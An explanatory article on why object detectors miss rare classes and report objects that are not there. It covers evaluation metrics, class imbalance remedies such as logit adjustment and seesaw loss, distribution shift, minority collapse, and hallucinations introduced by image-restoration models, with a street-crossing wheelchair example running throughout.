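# Missed Rare Objects and Invented Objects in Machine Perception

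## What does it mean for a perception model to drop or invent an object?

Machine perception is the automatic interpretation of data from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors. One of its basic tasks is object detection, or finding and naming the objects in an image. Traffic counters, driverless cars, warehouse robots and programs that search blood smears for parasites rely on object detection, and nearly all of them now use models trained on labelled examples.

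A perception model drops an object when the object is present but the model returns no usable detection under the object's own class. If that kind of object was scarce in the training data, the error is rare-object erasure. Semantic hallucination is when the model reports an object or a label that the scene does not support. Whether an output counts as an error depends on conventions that people choose: which classes are on the list, how closely the predicted box must match the labeled one, and what score is too low to keep.

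### From image to score

A detector takes in an image and returns a set of detections. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes each detection as a box, a class label and a score that expresses confidence in the label. Some models return a mask, a pixel-by-pixel outline of the object, instead of a box. The developers fix the list of classes before training, and everything outside the list is background, which the detector should not report. If the list contains only "person" and "dog", solid objects such as trees, fences and frisbees are background, as are sky and asphalt.

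Many detectors find objects by eliminating candidate regions. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (Gaba, 2025) describes a two-stage design in which one network extracts visual features, another proposes regions that may hold an object, and a final part classifies each region and adjusts its box. Faster R-CNN, the classic detector of this type, proposes 1,000 regions for a 640-by-480-pixel image. The software then discards regions whose class scores all fall below a threshold, along with boxes that mostly overlap a higher-scoring box.

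To score the result, human annotators draw boxes, called the ground truth, around the objects in a set of test images. The usual measure of agreement between a predicted box and a true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 30 pixels too far to the right, they share 14,000 square pixels and together cover 26,000, so the IoU is 0.54. At 40 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43. With the common cut-off of 0.5, the predicted box passes at 30 pixels but fails at 40.

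*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for sorting detection errors, counts a detection as a true positive if it has the same class as a true box and overlaps it by more than a set cut-off. Each true box can match only one detection. Everything else the detector reports is a false positive, including a second correct box on the same object. A true box without a match is a false negative. True negatives rarely appear in detection results, as *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) notes; an image has no natural number of empty places to count.

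Details of the rule vary. When several detections could match the same object, Bolya and colleagues choose the one with the highest overlap, whereas Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, match detections in order of confidence, starting with the highest. For detectors that place objects in three dimensions, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, check whether the centre of the detection lies within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of the true centre instead of using IoU.

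Two ratios follow from the counts, each computed for one class at a time:

- recall = true positives / all true objects of the class
- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

*Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains that raising the confidence threshold increases false negatives (missed objects) and reduces false positives (invented objects), so recall falls while precision tends to improve.

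Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single threshold. Suppose a test set contains five wheelchair users, and a detector reports "wheelchair user" three times, with scores of 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong) and 0.6 (correct). After each report, in order of score, precision is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and recall is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Researchers conventionally replace each precision with the best value at that recall or any higher one, and take the area under the resulting curve, which here is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.33, or 33%. The three people the detector never found add nothing to the area. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes. For COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, researchers also average over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95.

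### One wheelchair user, four outcomes

Suppose developers train a detector for a camera above a street crossing on 100,000 boxes, of which 90,000 mark cars, 9,900 mark pedestrians and 100 mark wheelchair users. "Car" is a head class, with many examples; "wheelchair user" is a tail class, with very few.

The numbers for the imaginary crossing are invented, and they make wheelchairs more common than they are in nuScenes, a large driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, lists 493,322 boxes for cars in the dataset. The data card *nuScenes* lists 208,240 for adult pedestrians and 503 for wheelchairs, or 0.04% of all boxes, against 0.1% at the imaginary crossing. The original paper, *nuScenes* (2019), reports a ratio of 1 to 10,000 between the least and most common classes. Detectors also score lower on rare classes, because frequent classes dominate training.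 Ma and colleagues cite a detector combining camera and laser data that reached 79.8% mAP on the common classes of nuScenes and 9.2% on the rare ones. In *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), which names wheelchairs and strollers among its uncommon objects, a laser-based detector found cars consistently but stayed under 10% AP on nearly half of the classes.

Wheelchair users do not seem to be inherently hard to recognise. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes from a height of four metres and trained seven detectors on the footage, which contained many examples of each. At an IoU cut-off of 0.5, AP for people alone in a wheelchair ranged from 62.7% to 88.9%, higher than the 51.7% to 66.2% for ordinary pedestrians. The evidence is limited, because the people filmed were graduate students playing the parts in one car park on one day, with three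 wheelchairs between them. Still, it suggests that the trouble at the imaginary crossing comes mostly from having only 100 examples.

Now a wheelchair user enters the crossing. The detector may return no box at all. It may return a correct box with a score too low to survive the threshold. It may draw a good box and attach the label "pedestrian". And on some other occasion it may report a wheelchair user where nobody is. The effect on the counts differs:

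| What the detector returns | Count for "wheelchair user" | Count for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| No box | one false negative | none |
| Correct box, score below the threshold | one false negative | none |
| Good box, labelled "pedestrian" | one false negative | one false positive |
| "Wheelchair user" on empty road | one false positive | none |

When a detection threshold removes a low-scoring box, users of the output cannot tell whether the detector produced that box or none at all. Lowering the threshold can recover only a box that the detector produced. Suppose a detector gives a wheelchair user's box a score of 0.22. Adeniji et al. kept every detection scoring at least 0.10 for their error analysis, so by their rule the detector found the person. Miller and colleagues discarded everything under 0.3, so by their rule it missed the person. An operator can recover this detection by lowering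 the threshold, but doing so also increases false alarms.

A detector can produce a false negative even when it returns a box near the object. When Miller and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on COCO, it failed on 28.8% of the objects. Under the categories of Bolya and colleagues, the detector missed the object outright in 47.2% of those failures. In another 41.6%, a detection overlapped the object but fitted it badly, sometimes with the wrong label as well. A box that covers a wheelchair but cuts off the user's head and shoulders could fall in this group, although a driver-assistance system might still brake for it.

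When a model labels some other object "pedestrian", it drops the true class from the output and invents a pedestrian. Bolya and colleagues account for both errors by pairing the false positive with a false negative. They weigh each type of error by correcting it artificially and measuring how much average precision (AP) rises. For a wrong label, they correct the class, which turns the false positive into the missing true positive. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, by Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, lists an object of interest that receives another label only as a false negative, and reserves "false positive" for background and unknown objects. This leaves out the invented pedestrian, which is still passed to any downstream system that reads the output.

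The two halves of the error also affect the metrics very unequally. Suppose the crossing has the same mix as the training data and the detector is perfect except that it labels all 100 wheelchair users "pedestrian". Precision for pedestrians is still 99%, because 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrian labels are correct, but recall for wheelchair users is zero, because the same 100 errors cover the whole class.

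Ma and colleagues argue that a detector which finds a child but labels the child an adult has done better than one which finds nobody, and their supplementary score treats confusions between related classes more leniently. This seems right for a car that has to stop. It is less convincing for a crossing light that is supposed to stay green longer for wheelchair users, because the camera is there only to tell them apart from other pedestrians. Liu and colleagues' detectors often confused people using canes with ordinary pedestrians, and AP for cane users at the 0.5 cut-off never exceeded 26.5%. Scarcity is unlikely to explain that result, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the thinness of the cane.

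Whether "pedestrian" is the wrong label for a wheelchair user depends on the class list. *InfraParis* (2023), a driving dataset, puts wheelchair users under "rider", together with cyclists, skateboarders and people on horseback. The supplement to the conference paper *nuScenes* (2020) assigns wheelchairs to "void" in the official nuScenes challenges. This class is excluded from scoring, so a detector could miss every wheelchair without lowering its score.

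### Three kinds of shift

So far the crossing resembles the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Its three forms affect the counts differently.

When fog settles on the crossing or the city replaces the camera, the same cars and people look different and produce different pixels. The distribution of images given a class changes while the list of classes stays the same. Dhamija and colleagues show how snow or rain can lead a detector to mislabel a familiar object. A change of appearance does not always raise the overall miss rate. In tests by Miller and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 28.4% of the objects in a collection of low-light photographs, about the same as on COCO, but 37.5% when a person turned objects at odd angles in front of a robot. These figures are only a rough comparison because the collections contain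 different classes.

Label shift occurs when the frequencies of classes change but each class looks the same as before. Suppose the city moves the camera from the crossing to a hospital entrance, where half of the people arriving use wheelchairs. The detector finds 40% of wheelchair users and mislabels 1% of pedestrians as wheelchair users, and both rates stay the same after the move. At the crossing, 10,000 people include 100 wheelchair users. The detector reports 40 of them correctly and adds 99 false reports, so precision is 29%. At the hospital, 10,000 people include 5,000 wheelchair users. The detector finds 2,000 of them and adds 50 false reports, so precision rises to 98% even though the detector hasn't changed. Recall is still 40%, but the number of wheelchair users missed rises from 60 to 3,000.

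Some new objects, such as delivery robots crossing the street, may also fit no class on the detector's list. These are out-of-distribution (OoD) objects, and the correct output for them is no box. Dhamija and colleagues argue that training on background cannot reliably produce this result, because there are infinitely many possible unlisted objects and a training set can include only a few. They ran detectors limited to the 20 classes of an older benchmark on pictures of objects outside those classes, such as elephants, clocks and scissors. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93.

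Standard scoring never records an omission for objects that aren't on the list, though it can record an invention. Ignoring the delivery robot therefore doesn't count as an error, and neither would ignoring a fallen tree across the road.

### What researchers call these errors

"Erasure" and "hallucination" are not settled technical terms. Most papers call a dropped object a "false negative" or "missed detection". Bolya and colleagues use "missed" more narrowly, excluding objects lost because of a wrong label or a badly placed box. When such errors occur, the "missed" rate from their toolkit is lower than the false-negative rate.

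The terms for invented objects are less settled. Bolya and colleagues call a detection "hallucinated" when its box overlaps no labelled object by more than a tenth. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, use "hallucination" for overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which they count as false positives. Researchers who follow Dhamija and colleagues in treating detection as an open-set problem, meaning that unlisted classes appear at test time, call the same failure an open-set error. All of these descriptions can apply if the detector at the crossing labels a delivery robot "pedestrian", but none applies if it labels a wheelchair user "pedestrian", because wheelchair users are on the list and the box is on a real, labelled person. Bolya and colleagues would call that a classification error, though it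 is still a semantic hallucination in the broad sense, since nothing in the scene supports the label.

The same categories are now used for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) applies them by dividing misses by the number of real objects, but every other type of error by the number of predictions. A miss rate and a hallucination rate from the same test can therefore have different denominators, in which case their sum is meaningless.

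## Why does uneven training data make a detector miss rare classes?

At the imaginary crossing, the training set contains 99 pedestrians for every wheelchair user. A detector learns that ratio along with the look of each class, so it tends to choose "pedestrian" whenever an image is ambiguous. Even a detector that has learned its training data perfectly can do this. A handful of examples also may not show what a rare class looks like, and correcting for frequency cannot fix that.

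### How training frequencies enter the score

For each region of an image, the last layer of a detector computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class.

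Imagine a large set of training images that look the same to the model, and let q be the share that show wheelchair users. If the model gives them all the probability p for "wheelchair user", its average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. Training therefore pulls the output towards the actual share of wheelchair users among similar-looking training images. Statisticians call this share the posterior probability, and Bayes' rule splits it into two factors:

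P(class | image) ∝ P(image | class) × P(class)

The probability a detector gives a class depends on how typical the image is of that class and how common the class is in the training data. Suppose a parked van half hides someone at the kerb, and the model must choose between "wheelchair user" and "pedestrian". A wheelchair user is 50 times as likely as a pedestrian to produce the visible part of the image, but the training data contains 99 pedestrians for every wheelchair user. The odds are therefore 50 to 99, so the model gives "wheelchair user" a probability of 50/149, or 34%, and returns "pedestrian".

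Clearer evidence in the image can outweigh the training ratio. The probability that the object is a wheelchair user is 91% if the evidence favours that class by 1,000 to 1, but only 5% if it does so by 5 to 1. The training ratio matters most when the view is poor or the rare class resembles a common one.

"Pedestrian" is still the best guess for the half-hidden figure if the aim is to make the fewest errors, since 66 of every 100 such images at this crossing show pedestrians. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) argue for minimizing the balanced error instead, which is the average of the error rates for each class. A classifier that always answers "pedestrian" misclassifies about 1% of the people at the crossing, but its balanced error is 50%, because its error rate is 0% for pedestrians and 100% for wheelchair users.

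### Removing the frequency term

To minimise the balanced error, a classifier should choose the class under which the image is most likely, whatever the class frequencies. In logarithms, Bayes' rule turns the frequency into a separate term that a developer can subtract. This is logit adjustment:

adjusted logit of class y = f_y(x) − τ log π_y

Here f_y(x) is the model's logit for image x, π_y is the share of class y in the training data, and τ is a scaling factor, usually 1. For the half-hidden figure, the logit for "wheelchair user" starts 0.68 below the logit for "pedestrian". The adjustment adds 4.61 to the first and 0.01 to the second, which puts "wheelchair user" 3.91 ahead. That gap corresponds to odds of 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

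Developers can apply this formula to a finished model. Menon and colleagues also build it into training, where an example of class y incurs the loss

log[1 + Σ (π_y′ / π_y)^τ · e^(f_y′ − f_y)]

with the sum running over all other classes y′. For a wheelchair user, the "pedestrian" term is 99 times its usual size, so the correct logit needs an extra lead of 4.6 to reach the same loss. For a pedestrian, the "wheelchair user" term shrinks by the same factor. Developers should choose one version or the other, since using both subtracts the frequencies twice.

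A seemingly simpler method, multiplying the loss of each rare example by a large number, often achieves little. Menon and colleagues explain that a large network can fit every training example, and a loss of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. Another method adjusts the last layer, which computes each class's logit from a list of weights. Common classes tend to end up with larger weights, so some developers divide each list by its norm, or overall size. Gaba used this method on a detector. Menon and colleagues found that whether common classes get larger weights depends on the training algorithm. With one standard optimiser (stochastic gradient descent with momentum), the norms rose with class frequency, but with another (Adam), they were either unrelated to frequency or larger for rare classes.

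Menon and colleagues tested logit adjustment on image classification, in which the model labels a whole picture without drawing boxes. The table shows the balanced error in per cent, with τ = 1. "LT" marks datasets from which researchers removed images to create a long tail. iNaturalist consists of photographs of plants and animals.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Adjusted afterwards | Adjusted in the loss |
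|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6 | 58.2 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 33.6 |

Most of the improvement requires no retraining. The models had evidently learned visual features that separate some rare classes from common ones, but the last layer still favored the common classes. Most of the error remains after the correction, though, and some of it would exist even with balanced data because these datasets are difficult.

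Part of the remainder comes from the formula's assumptions. The formula requires accurate probabilities, which neural networks often don't give, so Menon and colleagues allow τ to vary. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the label counts with the class frequencies that a trained model has in effect learned, estimated from its average output. This raised the accuracy of a range of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist.

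A deeper limitation is that the derivation assumes each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a few examples of a rare class cannot guarantee this. If all 100 wheelchair users in the training set sit in manual chairs, the model may treat a large powered chair as unlikely for a wheelchair user. Subtracting the log frequency does not correct this.

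### How common examples push rare scores down

The same bias is visible in the individual steps of training. For one training example, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class j is

- p_j − 1 if j is the correct class
- p_j if it is any other class

Each training step moves the logits against the slope. If p is the model's probability for "wheelchair user", each wheelchair user example therefore raises that class's logit in proportion to 1 − p, and each pedestrian example lowers it in proportion to p. Suppose both classes start with a probability of 0.5. The 100 wheelchair users push the logit up with a total force of 50, while the 9,900 pedestrians push it down with a force of 4,950. The two forces balance, at 99 each, when p has fallen to 0.01. So until the model learns to tell the two classes apart, p settles at the share of wheelchair users in the data.

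Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition*, presented this suppression as a new perspective on rare classes. The arithmetic suggests that it is largely the frequency term again, seen during training instead of at the end. But their account adds the claim that the downward pushes outweigh the few examples from which the model could learn what the rare class looks like. *The Equalization Losses* (2022) supports the premise with measurements on LVIS, a collection with more than 1,200 object classes, some of which have only a handful of training images. The ratio of upward to downward pushes, summed over training, was close to 1 for head classes and close to 0 for tail classes. The same paper proposes, as a hypothesis, that this imbalance is the main obstacle for tail classes.

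Tan and colleagues' remedy, equalization loss, removes some of the downward pushes. Their detector answers a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and p̂_j is the probability it gives to the correct answer for class j. For a candidate region r, the loss is

−Σ w_j log p̂_j, with w_j = 1 − E(r) · T(f_j) · (1 − y_j)

E(r) is 1 if the region contains an object and 0 if it is background. T(f_j) is 1 if class j appears in less than a chosen share of the training images, and y_j is 1 if j is the correct class. The weight w_j is zero only when class j is rare and the region contains an object of another class. Training examples of pedestrians therefore no longer lower the "wheelchair user" score, but examples of empty road still do.

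On an early version of LVIS, the change raised AP for rare classes from 7.2% to 11.3%, while AP for frequent classes fell from 25.4% to 25.1%. When Tan and colleagues also removed the pushes from background, rare AP rose to 12.5%, but frequent AP fell to 23.1% and the detector invented more objects. Rare AP leaves out many of these invented objects because LVIS counts a false positive only if annotators checked the image for that class.

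Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation*, shrink the pushes gradually instead of cutting them off. Seesaw loss keeps the softmax but, for an example of class i, multiplies the term of each competing class j by S = M × C:

- M = (N_j / N_i)^0.8 if class i has more examples so far than class j, otherwise 1
- C = (σ_j / σ_i)² if the model gives the wrong class j a higher probability than the correct class i, otherwise 1

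N is the number of examples and σ is the predicted probability. When the training example is a pedestrian, M for "wheelchair user" is (100 / 9,900)^0.8, or 0.025, so the downward push on the "wheelchair user" score becomes very small. If the model gives that pedestrian a probability of 0.6 for "wheelchair user" and 0.3 for "pedestrian", C is 4 and S rises to 0.10. C is meant to limit false positives, which become more likely when the penalty for them shrinks.

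Wang and colleagues report that seesaw loss raised rare AP on the later version of LVIS from 0.8% to 18.1%, but the weak baseline exaggerates the gain. Repeat-factor sampling, which shows the detector images of rare classes more often, reached 16.6% with ordinary cross-entropy and 20.6% with seesaw loss. Background again needed separate treatment. Most candidate regions contain no object, so every object class is rare compared with background, and M would reduce how strongly background examples push down the scores of all object classes. Giving the object-or-background decision its own branch raised rare AP from 16.0% to 19.6% in a smaller model.

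Both losses are old, and their results don't indicate current scores. They are still evidence that much of the failure on rare classes came from the training procedure, since the images stayed the same. Their benefits also depend on the setup. Tan and colleagues found that a softmax version of equalization loss improved accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 34.7% to 36.4% with a small network. When Menon and colleagues ran a version with a larger network, balanced error rose from 53.1% to 54.0%.

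### When rare classes merge

Severe imbalance can also make rare classes indistinguishable from each other. The last layer stores a vector of weights for each class and multiplies it with the image's feature vector to get the class's score, or logit. If two classes have the same weight vector, they get the same score for every image.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, analysed where these vectors end up after long training. With equal numbers of examples per class, the vectors spread as far apart as they can. For ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. As the data become more uneven, the vectors of the rare classes move together, and past a certain ratio of common to rare examples they coincide, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. If the crossing also had 100 examples each of strollers and delivery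 carts, a collapsed classifier would give "wheelchair user", "stroller" and "delivery cart" equal probabilities whatever the image showed.

Developers usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which limits how long the vectors can be. Within that limit, training spreads out the vectors of common classes and squeezes the rare ones together, because this lowers the loss on nearly all examples and raises it on only a few.

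Fang and colleagues' analysis makes strong simplifications. It replaces everything below the last layer with feature vectors that can be chosen freely for each training image, as long as their average squared length stays within a cap. It puts a similar cap on the class vectors, leaves out the bias term (a constant that real classifiers add to each logit), allows only two class sizes, and assumes that training finds the best solution. They located the threshold by solving this model numerically. They proved only that the differences between the rare classes' vectors vanish in the limit as the ratio grows towards infinity.

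Because the model treats features as free variables, the content of the images has no effect on it. A wheelchair would merge with a fire hydrant as readily as with a stroller, which seems unlikely in a real detector. The model also lacks a bias term, which could absorb part of the difference in class frequency. It has no background class, and its classes don't range gradually from common to rare as they do in real datasets.

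Fang and colleagues found the collapse in real networks. They trained two standard architectures on small pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles in ten classes, and cut the number of examples for three, five or seven of the classes. The angles between the rare class vectors shrank to zero once the ratio of common to rare examples was large enough. In another experiment, they kept five or six images per rare class and varied only the number for the common classes. Test accuracy on the rare classes fell when the ratio reached 1,000. In principle, then, adding pedestrian images could make a detector worse at recognising wheelchair users even if the number of wheelchair images stayed the same. The experiments tested only classifiers, so how often detectors reach this point is unknown.

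### Rare kinds within a common class

Class counts also don't show which examples are rare within a class. The 9,900 pedestrians may include one person in a mascot costume and one carrying a mattress overhead. Both are labeled "pedestrian", which is a common class, so neither logit adjustment nor the two losses help the detector find them.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that on long-tailed data, such as data with many rare classes, a learning algorithm may need to memorise labels to get close to the best achievable accuracy. By his informal definition, an algorithm memorises a training example's label if the resulting model predicts that label correctly, but would probably get it wrong had the example been missing from the training set. A model that fits single examples in this way may also be fitting noise.

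He reasons that a learner that sees a strange example only once cannot tell whether it is a fluke that will never recur or the first sample of a rare subtype. If the data have a long tail, many subtypes are rare enough to appear only once in the training set, and a fair number of them will turn up again in use. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 training boxes are the only examples of their subtypes, and each subtype has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the next object. A model that fits none of them, and cannot work out their labels from anything else, loses about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Without a long tail, most single examples would be flukes, and ignoring them would barely reduce accuracy.

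If the argument is right, a detector will find the mascot mainly when its training set contains a similar mascot and the model has fitted that example. Anything that prevents a model from fitting single examples should then do the most harm on rare subtypes. Minority collapse would prevent this fitting for rare classes, since Fang and colleagues note that a collapsed classifier cannot label all of its own training examples correctly.

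*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, observes that models probably memorise all tail examples, including mislabelled and useless ones, and that memorisation alone does not show which ones are useful. If an annotator labelled a mannequin "pedestrian", the detector may memorise that mistake just as it memorises the mascot. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far theorems about memorisation, proved in simplified settings, apply to ordinary datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefit of memorisation is larger than Feldman claimed, because memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

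### Rare classes that detectors find anyway

If frequency alone decided the outcome, the rarest class would always do worst. Luo, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Error-Decomposed Class-Conditional Fusion for Statistically Guaranteed Hard-Category Robust Perception*, provide a small counterexample from road inspection. Their training set has 5,743 boxes in eight classes of road damage, which they identify by letter codes. The class "cz", with 285 boxes, reached an AP of only 8.9% at an overlap cut-off of 0.5, whereas AP averaged over all eight classes was 58.2%. Two other classes had even fewer boxes:

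| Class | Training boxes | Share of errors that were missing boxes or wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| cz | 285 | 86% |
| ssf | 256 | 6% |
| hbgdf | 47 | 38% |

The last column shows the mix of errors within a class, so a low figure does not prove that the detector found most of the objects. Luo and colleagues describe "ssf" as having low error but give no AP for it or for "hbgdf". The validation set also has only 600 images. Still, "cz" and "ssf" are almost equally rare, and the detector's results on them were very different.

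Under Bayes' rule, a detector can still recognise a rare class if its appearance is distinctive enough. Images of an unmistakable class favour it by thousands to one, which outweighs a training ratio of 1 to 99. Images of a class that looks much like other classes give weaker evidence, and a detector can miss such a class even with plenty of training examples, as happened with the cane users filmed by Liu and colleagues.

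Rare classes often resemble other classes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection*, compiled aerial images with labels for 30 aircraft models and 106 classes of ship. The ship classes average 49 examples each, and many classes differ only in details, as the Boeing 777 and 787 do. On this dataset, detection methods designed for fine distinctions did worse than the ordinary detectors they were built on, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the crowding of similar classes. Their own method trains the detector to predict written attributes such as wing shape and to place each class in a family tree, so that what it learns about one class can help it detect related classes with few examples. They report consistent gains from adding this method to three existing detectors.

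Gaba offers a plausible but unproven geometric version of the same idea. The features of a tail class may form a small cluster inside the much larger cluster of a head class, where the flat boundary drawn by an ordinary last layer cannot isolate it. If so, adjusting the logits would move the boundary but still not separate the two classes, so Gaba also tried classifying each box by the nearest class centre among the features.

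Recent attempts to improve training have brought modest gains. Balanced group softmax makes each class compete only with classes of similar frequency. Gaba changed how this method groups classes and weighted the classes within each group, which raised mean AP on LVIS from 24.0% to 24.5%. Using eight groups made results worse because some groups had too few examples. Gaba calls 24.5% a new state of the art, but Wang and colleagues had reported 27.4% for boxes on the same version of LVIS in 2020, so the claim can hold only for a narrow set of comparable detectors.

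Luo and colleagues raised the AP for "cz" from 8.9% to 10.9% by combining the outputs of several of their main detectors in a way they used only for that class. They did not change the detectors' training. They also state that newer detector designs fail to solve the problem, but their comparison does not test the designs, because the newer detectors had trained from scratch for just four passes through the data and scored under 10% on all classes together.

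### What the correction costs common classes

Moving a decision boundary in favour of rare classes shrinks the region assigned to common ones. The table compares several corrections with ordinary training. LVIS figures are AP, and ImageNet-LT figures are accuracy, all in per cent.

| Correction | Test | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling every class equally (Tan and colleagues) | LVIS v0.5 | 25.4 → 21.9 | 7.2 → 7.3 |
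| Repeat-factor sampling (Tan and colleagues) | LVIS v0.5 | 25.4 → 24.7 | 7.2 → 12.2 |
| Equalization loss, softmax version at its strongest setting (Tan and colleagues) | ImageNet-LT | 53.2 → 46.5 | 8.0 → 16.4 |
| Dividing class weights by their norm (Wang and colleagues) | ImageNet-LT | 65.9 → 59.1 | 7.7 → 30.7 |
| Seesaw loss (Wang and colleagues) | ImageNet-LT | 65.9 → 67.1 | 7.7 → 21.4 |

Training methods meant to help rare classes vary a good deal in how they affect common ones. Sampling every class equally lowered scores for common classes by 3.5 points on LVIS and barely raised them for rare ones, perhaps because the detector saw the same few images repeatedly. Seesaw loss improved accuracy on both common and rare classes on ImageNet-LT, which suggests that ordinary training loses some accuracy unnecessarily. The largest gain for rare classes, however, came with a loss of nearly seven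 points for common ones.

Combining corrections worsens the trade-off between accuracy on common and rare classes. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares class-balanced sampling, logit adjustment and both together on CIFAR-100-LT. Logit adjustment alone gave 62.4% accuracy on common classes and 26.1% on rare ones. Adding balanced sampling raised rare-class accuracy to 31.4% but cut common-class accuracy to 48.7%, and overall accuracy dropped from 47.2% to 45.0%. This is consistent with Menon and colleagues' warning against subtracting the class frequencies twice, since balanced sampling already removes much of the frequency term.

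At the crossing, logit adjustment makes the detector mistake some members of the common class for wheelchair users. It labels every figure like the one behind the van "wheelchair user", and 66 of every 100 such labels are wrong as long as the crossing has the same mix of people as the training data. If the label keeps a light green for a few more seconds, these errors may be acceptable because the other 34 labels identify real wheelchair users. The adjustment would be a poor choice for a city that uses the camera to count wheelchair users, unless the mix of people in front of the camera has changed.

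## Where else is a rare object lost, and what does a change of setting add?

Training frequencies explain why a detector scores "pedestrian" above "wheelchair user" when it compares the two labels. Often, another step removes the person before that comparison can happen. Between the camera and the crossing light, an image may pass through clean-up software, a search for candidate regions, a score threshold, the removal of overlapping boxes and a tracker, and later steps can rarely restore what an earlier one dropped.

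### Image clean-up before detection

Some systems run a learned model on the image before the detector, to remove noise, sharpen detail or make a night scene look like day. Developers can train this model against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the model's outputs from real images of the desired kind. This training pushes the outputs as a group to resemble the real images, but doesn't by itself require each output to keep the objects in its input.

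Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained models to turn one type of brain scan into another. Half of the input scans showed a tumour. The models had to match the look of a set of target scans, and the share of these with tumours ranged from 0% to 100% across eleven versions. As that share rose, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the scans translated by CycleGAN, a method that needs no matching pairs of scans. A model trained on healthy targets removed tumours, and one trained only on targets with tumours added them to healthy brains.

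If no real target scan contains a tumour, any tumour in a translated scan marks that scan as a translation, so training favours removing the tumour. As a safeguard, CycleGAN trains a second model to turn the translation back into the original and penalises any difference. Cohen and colleagues point out that this safeguard can fail, because the translated scan can encode the information needed for the reconstruction without showing a recognisable tumour.

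The method that changed the apparent diagnosis least had no discriminator and instead minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference from a matching target scan. It still failed on tumours when its training scans contained none. When trained only on scans with tumours, it could translate healthy scans, probably because scans with tumours also contain healthy tissue. Without a discriminator, a model is not pushed to match the target set as a whole, but it still needs examples of the rare object.

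The experiment was deliberately extreme and used synthetic scans. The classifier that stood in for a doctor was right on only 80% of test scans. By analogy, a model that turns night images of the crossing into day images could redraw a wheelchair as something else if its daytime training images contained no wheelchairs. The analogy doesn't establish how often this would happen if those images included a few.

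Later work separates two kinds of invented detail. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, describe restoration as recovering an image x from a measurement

y = A(x) + n

where A is the process that degraded the image and n is noise. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the measurement: applying A to the restored image gives a different result from applying it to the true one. An extrinsic hallucination agrees with the measurement but is still wrong.

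Suppose a cheap sensor records only the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels. If the true values are 10 and 90, it records 50. Software that restores the pair can check its result by averaging the two values again. This check rejects 10 and 30, which average 20, but accepts 90 and 10, which average 50, although the bright pixel is now on the wrong side. No check against the measurement can catch this error, because the sensor didn't record how the brightness was divided between the two pixels. Catching it requires the true image or outside knowledge of the scene.

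Kim and colleagues injected intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into restored brain scans and trained a network to detect them from the restored image and the measurement. They report the network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random altered image as more suspect than a random unaltered one, where guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 on intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 on extrinsic ones, and 0.73 on hand-labelled outputs of real restoration models.

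Standard measures of image quality did worse, even with the true image for comparison. LPIPS scored 0.51 and 0.50 on the two kinds of hallucination. MS-SSIM scored 0.79 on intrinsic hallucinations but 0.21 on extrinsic ones, so it rated the image with the invented detail higher about four times in five. People are not a reliable reference either, since two experts who marked hallucinated areas in 50 images had low agreement. Kim and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose, so their results show how hard such errors are to find but don't measure how often restoration models make them.

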